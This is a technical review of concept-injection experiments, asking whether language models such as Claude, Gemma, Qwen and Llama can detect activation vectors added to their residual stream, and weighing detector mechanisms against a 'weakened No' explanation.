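# How language models might detect activations injected into them: candidate internal mechanisms

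## Injecting a concept and asking the model whether it noticed

Concept injection tests whether a language model can report on its own internal state. Researchers take a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as "bread", and add it to the model's activations while the model processes a prompt. They then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so if the model answers "yes" more often with one, it must be responding to something inside the network.

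Asking a model about its thoughts without injecting a concept provides little evidence of introspection, because models train on enormous amounts of human writing about inner life and can produce convincing descriptions of mental states that match nothing in their computations. Introspection is hard to characterize even in people, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts a long dispute over whether it is closely tied to consciousness or an elaborate illusion. Injecting a concept gives the experimenter a known fact to check the model's report against. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, devised the test and published it in October 2025. Other groups have since repeated it on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and examine.

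### How a transformer arrives at "Yes" or "No"

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the steps as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

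$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

A transformer's attention and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream holds the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes it as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds halfway up the network joins this sum, and every later layer can read it.

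An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It compares the stream at that position with many learned patterns, one per neuron, and each neuron that responds adds its output vector to the stream. The response is nonlinear, so a neuron can stay inactive until some combination of inputs passes a threshold.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. Heads can read only from the current and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, and the software stores them for reuse. If a researcher alters the stream at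 some token, the keys and values that later layers compute there are altered too, and they stay altered in storage after the injection stops.

After the last layer, an operation called unembedding converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. When a reply begins with "Yes" or "No", the choice depends on the difference between those two tokens' logits at the last position before the reply. Every proposed detection mechanism is an explanation of how an injection changes that difference.

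Researchers study such explanations with a small set of tools. The logit lens applies the unembedding step to the stream at a middle layer, showing which words that state already makes likely. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, caution that the information present there may differ from what the model goes on to use. Ablation removes one component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero as *Beyond Transcription* (2025) does in speech-recognition models, to test whether a behavior needs that component. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the different answer. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP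 layer, built from units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object to relying on transcoders because their features may not exactly match the model's own computation.

### Making the vector and adding it

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) computes concept vectors by subtraction. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and recorded its activation at the last token before the reply. He did this for 50 target words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "bread", and subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words from each result. This largely cancels whatever the prompts have in common, such as the chat format and the request to talk about something, so most of what remains is specific to the word. Researchers usually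 check a vector by adding it to the model's activations and seeing whether the output drifts toward the topic. If it does, the vector carries the concept, though Lindsey concedes that it may well carry other things too.

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic. With $h$ for the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, $v$ for the concept vector and $\alpha$ for the strength,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

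Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, use this form as well. The size of the push then depends on the length of $v$ as well as on $\alpha$, and a push that is large in one layer may be slight in another where activations are longer. Zou and colleagues therefore shrink $v$ to length one and scale it by the length of the activation it lands on:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

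Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, do nearly the same with the typical length of activations at that layer, so that $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as a normal activation. Their main setting is $\alpha = 4$. This isn't equivalent to a strength of 4 under the plain formula, so comparing strengths across papers requires checking which formula each one uses. Rubin and colleagues note that even the scaled version doesn't guarantee equal disruption.

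The choice of token positions matters more than the choice of formula. Lindsey's injection begins at the line break just before the question and continues through every token of the reply. The concept vector is therefore in the residual stream at the position where the model chooses "Yes" or "No", and an MLP layer there can respond to it directly. Attention to earlier altered tokens may help but isn't necessary.

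Some experiments add the vector only to one earlier stretch of text. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) add it only to the tokens of a target sentence. Zou and colleagues add it only to one of ten labeled tokens, and the model then has to say which one or answer "none". Since nothing is added at the position where the model answers, information about the change can get there only through attention heads that read keys and values from the altered tokens. Any explanation of how the model detects the injection in these experiments therefore has to include attention.

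In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a concept during a first conversational turn whose text is fixed in advance, then switch the injection off before asking the model about it. The model therefore can't be reacting to an ongoing injection or to strange words it wrote earlier. Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy*, a skeptical replication, leaves the injection on during the answer, and the *Latent Introspection* team objects to this in a reply beneath it. A finding from one design may not hold in the other.

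### Lindsey's experiment

In the prompt, the user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind, and that they will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, the user asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Lindsey ran this experiment on nine Claude models, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination.

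Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it answered yes, named the concept correctly, claimed the detection before mentioning the word, and was coherent. The order matters most because a model that writes "amphitheaters" and then remarks on it could have inferred the injection from its own text, as an outside reader could.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The exact 20% figure deserves little weight because it represents roughly ten successes in fifty trials, at the best of the settings tried. The true false positive rate could also be as high as about 3%. Neither uncertainty is large enough to explain the difference between the two rates.

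Detection depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. Opus 4.1 did best when the vector was injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers, at strengths of 2 and 4. With weaker injections, the model usually reported nothing. With strong ones, the concept dominated the response. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", the model said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Injections in late layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without noticing anything odd, or notice only after it had said the word. Some replies denied any injected thought while plainly showing its influence. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, the model denied noticing a thought and then said that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

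Several controls address more mundane explanations. Injection might make the model say yes to everything, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?", "Are you a human?") and found no rise in yes answers. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming a detection might be the easiest way to do so. To test this, one version of the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported detections on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked far less well, succeeding on 9 of 100 trials even when their length matched that of a strength-8 concept vector.

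However, the results depended a good deal on how the question was framed. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognize the injected concept in only 2 of 50 replies.

The basic effect clearly also occurs in models not made by Anthropic. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 3.6% to 53.9% of trials and Llama on 4.3% to 31.7%. Qwen had no false positives in 30 control runs, and Llama had none in 50. Those control samples are small, and the percentages exclude garbled and off-topic replies.

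### What the percentages count

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026), which mainly studies the open-weight model Gemma3-27B, separates four rates that are easy to confuse.

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials on which the model reports an injection, whether or not it names the concept |
| False positive rate | Trials without injection on which the model reports one |
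| Introspection rate | Injection trials on which the model both reports an injection and names the concept correctly |
| Forced identification rate | Injection trials on which the model names the concept after the researchers have written the "yes" for it |

For forced identification, the researchers begin the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. This measures only whether the model can name the injected concept, regardless of whether it would have reported an injection on its own.

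Lindsey's 20% is an introspection rate, which is stricter than the detection rates that most later papers lead with. The difference can be large. At a strength of 2, Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 10.8% of trials, but both reported it and named the concept on only 4.6%. A detection rate can also only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate. The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, reported injections on around 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one.

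### Why naming the concept is the easy part

Naming the injected concept ("the thought is about bread") takes a simpler mechanism than answering "yes" when asked about an injection, even though it seems more impressive. The bread vector comes from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about bread. Adding it to the residual stream raises the logits of "bread" and related words, which is all that steering a model toward a topic involves. Once the reply has reached "the thought is about", the model only needs to output the word that the vector has already made probable.

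The errors are consistent with this explanation. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept they had injected. If the model had clear access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should tend to be related to that concept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that the vector was no longer added during the reply, correct naming dropped sharply.

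A concept can sometimes be named even when the injection is no longer active. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design, after the injection was turned off, a readout near the final layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could still pick out many of the nine test concepts from a list. With the best of 24 prompts, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". The stored keys and values evidently hold some of the concept's content, which attention can retrieve. That content then makes the concept's words more likely, much as an active injection would.

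There is no obvious reason why injecting a bread vector would make the model more likely to say "yes", and the model still answered "no" to Lindsey's control questions when the same vectors were injected. A correct "yes" has to depend on how the model's internal state relates to the rest of the context. For example, bread-related activity is normal in a conversation about baking but out of place in one about interpretability experiments. Macar and colleagues therefore focus on detection, which the proposed mechanisms are meant to explain.

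### What a mechanism has to account for

Lindsey points out that the models never encountered injections in training, so whatever produces the reports must have developed for some other use or be a side effect. A convincing account should establish which of these is true.

A detector of injected activations also needs a baseline that changes with the prompt. Activations on a recipe are very different from activations on a legal contract, so a detector tuned to one baseline would trigger at almost any change of subject.

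Models detect some injected concepts more reliably than others. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, which detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A simple classifier given only the concept vectors could sort them into these two groups with 75.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection therefore depends on the direction of the injected vector, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the model merely registers that a large disturbance has occurred.

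The effect of direction is less clear. Zou and colleagues found that when they injected random vectors of the same length, their models located the injection less often than chance. But in Rubin and colleagues' strongest setting, where half of the trials used random vectors, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 picked the right sentence out of nine in 89.6% of trials. Even if it was right on every concept-vector trial, it must have been right on at least 79% of the random ones. The two studies used different models, layers and injection strengths, any of which could explain the different results.

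Finally, false alarms are rare. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals raise them often, so a low rate isn't guaranteed. A mechanism sensitive enough to detect an injected concept must not respond to ordinary variation in activations when nothing has been injected, or something else must suppress the "yes" answer.

Some of the candidate explanations are compatible, since some describe a computation and others describe the parts that carry it out. Sridharan argues for the most deflationary view, that there is no detector and injection merely weakens the model's confident "No". Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector that responds when activations depart from what the context makes likely. Macar and colleagues trace a circuit in the MLP layers, where features that respond to the injection switch off later features that promote a default "No". Zou and colleagues point to attention heads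 that pick up altered states at earlier positions. One group of these heads influences whether the model reports a change, and another helps select the position it names. The last possibility, which Lindsey considers the most prosaic, is that the model has several narrow circuits that each handle one kind of test, rather than a single faculty.

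## No detector at all: injection weakens a default "No"

The simplest explanation of these reports involves no detector. When asked whether it notices an injected thought, a model normally prefers "No" by a wide margin. Adding a large vector to the residual stream disturbs much of what later layers compute, which may weaken the preference for "No" enough that the model answers "Yes" on some trials. If the injection is still active, the vector also leads the model to name the concept, a step that Sridharan calls concept leakage. The reply looks like detection followed by identification, although no part of the network detected the injection.

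### Pushing toward "Yes" or shrinking toward zero

Write $g$ for the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If the model must choose between those two words, the probability of "Yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of zero means even odds, and a negative gap means "No" is likelier.

"Yes-bias" can refer to two hypotheses about how injection changes this gap, $g$. A push adds the same amount on every question, so that $g' = g + b$ with $b > 0$. Compression multiplies every gap by a fraction, so that $g' = cg$ with $c$ between 0 and 1, which brings the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" closer together. Both make "Yes" more likely on "Is the Earth flat?", but on "Is the Earth round?" a push makes "Yes" more likely while compression makes it less likely.

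Suppose an injection halves every gap:

| Gap before | P(yes) before | Gap after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | −4 | 0.018 |

The question that starts at −8 moves four times as far in logits as the one that starts at −2, but over 50 trials each, it would gain only about one "Yes" answer while the other would gain seven or eight. Someone counting answers might conclude that injection affects only one of the questions, even though the same halving acts on both. Sridharan raises this objection to Lindsey's control questions, such as those about penguins, because Lindsey reported how often Claude answered "yes" but not how far the logits moved.

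In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 had no false alarms in 100 trials. A logit gap of −2 between "Yes" and "No" would give 12% false alarms, so the model's gap was probably −3.5 or lower. To reach 20% "Yes" from −3.5, the gap would have to shrink to about −1.4, or 40% of its original size. The same shrinkage would raise the "Yes" rate to only 4% on a control question with a gap of −8, and to less than 1% on one with a gap of −12. Increases that small are easy to miss, so answer counts alone can't rule out compression in Claude.

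### Questions with obvious answers

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet read the logits directly in open-weight models: Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and smaller Qwen and Llama models. Godet subtracted the activations on a greeting in ordinary type from those on the same greeting in capitals, and added the difference at the last token of the prompt. One prompt asked about an injected thought, and another asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" For both questions, the "Yes" logit started far below the "No" logit and rose relative to it along a similar curve as the injection grew stronger, until the model sometimes agreed that 1+1=3. At a strength of about 6, the model said "Yes" to the injection question but still said "No" to the sum, so a test at that strength alone would have looked like detection.

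A commenter on the post got less consistent results with Lindsey-style concept vectors in Gemma 2. With "water", the curves for the injection question and the control rose together. With "sandwich", they separated. With "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter version, the answer to the injection question moved to "Yes" while the control stayed below its starting point. These are a few chosen examples, but neither a uniform push nor compression predicts the "logic" result.

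Hahami and colleagues' *Detecting the Disturbance* found the closest match between detection and control questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. It injected a vector into one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit was −3.96. Injecting at the strongest setting in the first layer raised this gap by 3.19 logits, and raised the gap on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

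Hahami and colleagues also report 97.3% accuracy for the strongest setting, but they subtracted the starting gap before scoring, so any movement toward "YES" counts as a detection. A rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "NO" ahead, with "YES" at about 32%.

Equal shifts on different questions fit a push better than compression, unless the factual questions started from about the same gap. Neither version fits the results from layer 8 onward, where injections moved both gaps slightly toward "NO" on average. For the detection question, that is away from zero.

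Sridharan's post, which was online by late June 2026, is the broadest test of this kind. It covers 14 open-weight models from five families: Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. In each model, Sridharan injected 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths, 1,750 combinations in all, and measured the gap at the first token of a forced YES-or-NO answer. The introspection score compares how far injection moves the detection question with how far it moves factual questions whose answer is no:

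$$S = (g'_{\text{detect}} - g_{\text{detect}}) - (g'_{\text{fact}} - g_{\text{fact}})$$

The mean score was +0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to +0.163), but individual models scored far from zero. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

The narrow interval is misleading. Four of the 14 models have such extreme scores that an interval treating the models as the sample would extend about one logit on either side of the mean, even if the other ten scores were close to zero. The average mostly reflects large effects of opposite sign canceling out.

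The score also removes a push that shifts every gap equally, but it doesn't remove compression, which shrinks every gap in proportion to its size. If injection halves every gap, a detection question that starts at −2 rises by 1 and a factual question that starts at −8 rises by 4, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3. If the starting points are swapped, the score is +3. A model with no detector can therefore get a large score of either sign, and a model with a real detector can get a negative score.

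To account for different starting points, Sridharan plotted each question's gap before injection against how far injection moved it. Questions with strongly negative gaps moved furthest toward "YES", as compression predicts. However, anything that makes the gaps vary less between questions after injection would produce the same slope. A sharper test would check whether the detection question moves further than factual questions that start from the same gap.

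Reversing the questions distinguishes compression from a push toward "YES" more directly. Sridharan asked "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" along with factual questions whose answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?" Under injection, Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B all moved toward "NO" on the factual questions, which fits compression but not a push toward "YES".

Other models behaved differently:

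- Gemma-1B moved toward "YES" on both kinds of question.
- Qwen-14B moved toward "NO" on facts, but injection made it more inclined to call the trial a control.
- Mistral-123B moved toward "YES" on facts and toward "NO" on whether this was a control trial, which is what a working detector would produce.

When Sridharan grouped the results by starting gap instead of by model, most of the irregularity went away, and large gaps, whether positive or negative, shrank. Sridharan's best guess about the exceptions is that mentioning control trials confuses some models. That may be right, but then something besides compression also affects the answers.

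Sridharan kept injecting while the model answered, but the "Yes" doesn't always depend on that. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the user's turn, Qwen3-235B's detection rate hardly changed.

### When the question names the wrong concept

Sridharan also tested whether a model's "Yes" depends on which concept is injected. The prompt asked about a thought concerning oceans, and the injected vector represented either oceans or a distant concept, such as masquerades. If the model could read the concept from its own activations, the matching vector should have produced a larger shift toward "Yes". None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

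This counts against any mechanism in which the model says "Yes" because it recognizes the concept. It is consistent with both compression and a detector that registers a disturbance but not its content. Lederman and Mahowald attribute that kind of detector to Qwen and Llama.

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a more general problem, causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces a true report about an internal state by a route that doesn't pass through that state. Concept leakage is an example. They originally thought the "Yes" in Lindsey's experiment avoided this problem, because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection and so should have no direct route to the claim that one took place.

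A commenter replied with a story about a playwright who will win $1,000 if they work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a subject's brain and asks whether they feel anything. The playwright has the subject say yes and describe an aardvark, because that is an easy way to use the word. Similarly, if the vector inclines a model to talk about bread, the model might say "Yes" because this lets it bring up bread. Morris and Plunkett conceded the point and amended their post.

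Factual controls don't address this possibility, because a question about penguins gives the model no opportunity to mention bread. Lindsey's free-choice prompt is a better test, because Claude could mention bread without claiming a detection, and it still reported detections. Sridharan's forced YES-or-NO format doesn't let the model mention the concept, so a shift toward "YES" is unlikely to be a way of bringing it up.

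### Asking where instead of whether

Asking the model to locate an injection avoids the yes-or-no problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply a number. Each of the ten sentences received the injection in turn, so a model that always gave the same number would score 10%. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 and fell to chance or below by layer 11.

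In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Closer strengths were harder to tell apart.

Neither compression nor a push toward "Yes" can produce these results. Compression shrinks the differences among the ten number tokens but leaves their order unchanged, so the model's top choice of sentence would be the same as before the injection. The push doesn't raise any particular number above the others. The same reasoning applies to Zou and colleagues' test with ten labeled positions.

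Hahami and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of the answer, using a five-sentence version of the task. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most toward the altered sentence. The correct sentence number emerged gradually in the logit lens, with accuracy rising from 28% at layer 4 to 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. Meanwhile, the residual stream drifted back toward its normal course. They infer that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer. This fits the measurements, but an increase in attention doesn't establish that those heads cause the answer.

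Godet doubted that models could introspect until he ran a similar experiment, published as *Introspection via localization* (2025). When choosing among five sentences, models with about one billion parameters or more beat the 20% chance level, and larger models did better. Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at the best layer in a sweep, based on 50 predictions. Because this is the highest result from the sweep and the sample is small, the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

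A vector might also make the model choose the injected sentence whatever the question. To check this, Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" and accuracy fell to chance. A commenter then ran more controls on Qwen 2.5 14B and found that asking about abstractness located the injected sentence at least as well as asking about an injected thought. The commenter pointed out that the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have encoded abstractness. *Introspection via localization* therefore shows that information about the altered sentence reaches the answer, but not that the model represents the alteration as an injection.

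Llama 3.1 8B can locate an injection, yet its yes-or-no answers about injections look no different from its answers to factual questions. Godet suspects that the bottleneck is in verbalizing the detection. Alternatively, picking out an odd sentence and reporting an injection may be separate computations, and small models may have only the first. In either case, success at localization doesn't show that a "Yes" from these models reports a detected injection.

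### What a weaker "No" cannot produce

Pure compression multiplies the negative gap between "Yes" and "No" by a positive fraction, so the gap stays negative. "Yes" can approach even odds with "No" but not exceed them, and a model that always outputs its most likely token would never output "Yes". In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen answered "Yes" on more than half of usable trials at its best layer, so "Yes" must have become more likely than "No" for at least some concepts and injection strengths.

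Adding random noise to the compression explanation does not make it fit the data. *Introspection or confusion?* describes strong steering as driving gaps toward an average of about zero. Random scatter around that average would put roughly half of the concepts on the "Yes" side, but it should affect the factual questions in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 questions while injecting the ten concepts that Qwen detected best. On 17 of the 18 questions that Qwen answered "no" without an injection, the share of "yes" answers stayed below 3%. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%, and Qwen often guesses "apple". These figures pool all the layers, including some where detection was rare too, but they are far from one half.

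Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' data allow a test of both versions. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, or from roughly −4.8 to −0.4 in logits. To produce that rise, compression would have to shrink the logit gap between "yes" and "no" by about nine-tenths. The same compression would move a control question from −8 to −0.7, giving a 34% probability of "yes". On their 16 control questions, where the answer was obviously "no", that probability moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.

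A uniform push of 4.4 logits could have little visible effect on those questions if the probability of "yes" started low enough, but it would raise a probability of 50% to 99%. The six debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, averaged about 50% and moved by at most 8 points. Individual questions may have been far from that average, and converting averaged probabilities to logits is rough, but the discrepancies are too large for either version to be the whole explanation in this model. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so a large disturbance is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

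Lederman and Mahowald found a similar contrast inside the network. On trials where the model answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal level, before the last layers reduced it. On unrelated factual questions, injection generally lowered the ratio, whereas compression would have raised it on both kinds of question.

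These results don't rule out that injection pushes a model toward "yes" only on certain kinds of prompts. Lederman and Mahowald tested for this by asking the injected model, Qwen, whether a different model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet at many injection layers it said yes about that model as often as about itself. They then focused on layers where this happened less. Even at one of these, layer 30, with strength 6, when a prompt offered Qwen the sensation of having hands, it said it could feel them in 29% of trials. It also said yes in 16.3% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a question it always answered correctly without an injection.

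Detection rates at those layers were higher than any of these, so a prompt-specific push doesn't account for everything, though it probably accounts for a good deal. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier treated the difference between first-person and third-person answers as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in this when longer first-person prompts also produced few detections, which suggested that much of the difference came from prompt length.

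The weakened-"No" account works best for yes-or-no answers in small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the models Godet tested first. It also fits the extra "yes" answers to Lindsey's vaguer question about "anything unusual". Injection can also raise "yes" answers to unrelated questions that a model already finds difficult. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found increases of up to 25.8 points on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in several conditions the increase was larger than on the injection question. Compression can also lower the share of "yes" answers. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen said that household fires can destroy diamonds when nothing was injected, but said so only 51.5% of the time with an injection.

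Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are skeptical for a different reason. They accept that models can detect something, but argue that it may be any irregularity, including an odd prompt, rather than specifically a change to internal states. The three open-weight models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matching changes to the text. They object to calling this introspection, but still assume there is a detector, which the weakened-"No" account does not.

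## Comparing activations with what the context predicts

If a detector produces at least some of these reports, it must respond to some difference between injected and ordinary states. Lindsey's anomaly-detection hypothesis, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is that the detector responds to a mismatch between the activations and their context.

A detector with a fixed idea of "normal" is easy to build. Lindsey notes that a single MLP layer could do it by giving one neuron to each direction worth watching. Write $\mu$ for the expected activation, $w$ for the direction and $\theta$ for the deviation that the neuron tolerates. A simplified neuron would then output

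$$\max\bigl(0,\; w\cdot(h-\mu)-\theta\bigr)$$

If $\mu$ were fixed, training could store the constants $w\cdot\mu$ and $\theta$ in the neuron's bias. But $\mu$ changes with the prompt, so the network would first have to estimate from the surrounding text how far along $w$ the activation should lie. If earlier layers wrote that estimate into the residual stream along another direction $u$, a neuron with input weights $w-u$ could do the subtraction in one step. This is only one possible design. Lindsey says only that the real mechanism must be more sophisticated than a fixed baseline.

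He also suspects that the detector covers only some directions. Claude missed some concepts at injection strengths that were high enough for it to detect others, which would be odd if the detector monitored the whole activation space evenly.

### Why training would produce a detector

Lindsey doesn't say what other purpose the detector might have served during training, when no model met an injected concept.

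Lindsey is more specific about a different experiment, in which researchers wrote a word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. To answer, Claude has to judge how likely it was to produce that word. Lindsey gives two reasons why training might favor this ability. Knowing whether recent tokens were surprising tells a model how predictable the text is, which helps it predict what comes next. The ability also helps an assistant notice when a user has written part of its reply, a common way of getting around safety training.

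There is little evidence that the injection detector has the same origin. In Opus 4.1, the written-in-word test was most sensitive slightly past the middle of the network, while injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign of separate mechanisms. Text prediction also can't fully explain detection in Gemma3-27B, because the base version reported injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. Either pretraining doesn't build the detector, or it builds one without connecting it to the model's answer.

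### Three ways to measure a departure

"Leaving the expected range" could mean several things, which lead to different predictions. Let $\delta = h-\mu(c)$ be the difference between the actual activation $h$ and the activation $\mu(c)$ expected in context $c$.

The simplest detector responds when the length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, or just $\lVert h\rVert$, exceeds a threshold. If an injected vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the total length grows by 41%, whatever the concept. The rescaling step before each layer makes this harder to detect because it divides out the stream's overall length. Later layers would have to infer the injected vector's size from how large it is relative to the rest of the stream.

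A projection detector responds when $d\cdot\delta$ exceeds a threshold for one fixed direction $d$. It ignores everything at right angles to $d$, however large.

The remaining detector scales each part of the departure by how much activations normally vary in that direction. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(\delta)=\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the normal variances and covariances. If the axes vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the formula reduces to

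$$D(\delta)=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

A push of size 4 scores 4 along an axis with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.8 along an axis with a standard deviation of 5. A detector with a threshold of 3 would catch the push along the first axis but miss it along the second, where a push would need a size of 15 to reach the threshold. A push of size 4 pointing halfway between the two axes scores 2.9, nearly all of it from the first axis.

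| Detector | Two pushes of equal length | A push and its exact opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Length of $\delta$ | Equally detectable | Both detectable or neither |
| Projection on $d$ | The one further along $d$ is more detectable | At most one detectable |
| Scaled distance | The one along quieter axes is more detectable | Both detectable or neither |

The table assumes that the activation was at its expected value before the injection. Each of the three detectors outputs a single number that doesn't indicate which concept caused it, so the model would need another mechanism to name the concept.

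If the scaled distance covers every direction, random vectors should stand out more than concept vectors, but experiments found the opposite. Concept vectors come from differences between ordinary prompts, so they lie along axes where activations normally vary a lot. A random vector probably puts most of its length on axes where activations hardly vary. Yet in Claude, random vectors did much worse than concept vectors, and Zou and colleagues found that in three smaller models they produced no more reports than no injection at all. A detector of this type would have to ignore much of the space, as Lindsey suspected on other grounds.

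### Swapping parts of concept vectors

Macar and colleagues tested whether a single direction explains why Gemma3-27B detects some concepts and misses others. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, at a strength of 4, with 100 trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but 55 concepts were detected in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none. Gemma often detected garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, but never irony, karma, pillows or silk.

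Subtracting the average vector of the concepts below a 32% detection rate (the failure group) from the average of the rest (the success group) gave a mean-difference direction, $d$. Any concept vector is then the sum of a part along $d$ and a residual $r$ at right angles to it:

$$v=(v\cdot d)\,d+r$$

A projection swap replaced a concept's part along $d$ with that of a random concept from the other group. A residual swap kept the concept's own part along $d$ and replaced its residual with the other concept's.

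| Group | Original vector | Projection swapped | Residual swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failure concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The projection swap and the residual swap each closed between 38% and 47% of the gap between the two groups' rates, so Gemma's detection depends about as much on what remains after removing $d$ as on $d$ itself. If detection depended only on $d$, the projection swap would have exchanged the two groups' rates and the residual swap would have had no effect.

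The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Both the 44.4% and the 34.2% come from vectors that combine a success concept's part along $d$ with a failure concept's residual, so the ten-point difference must come from which concepts were paired or from noise.

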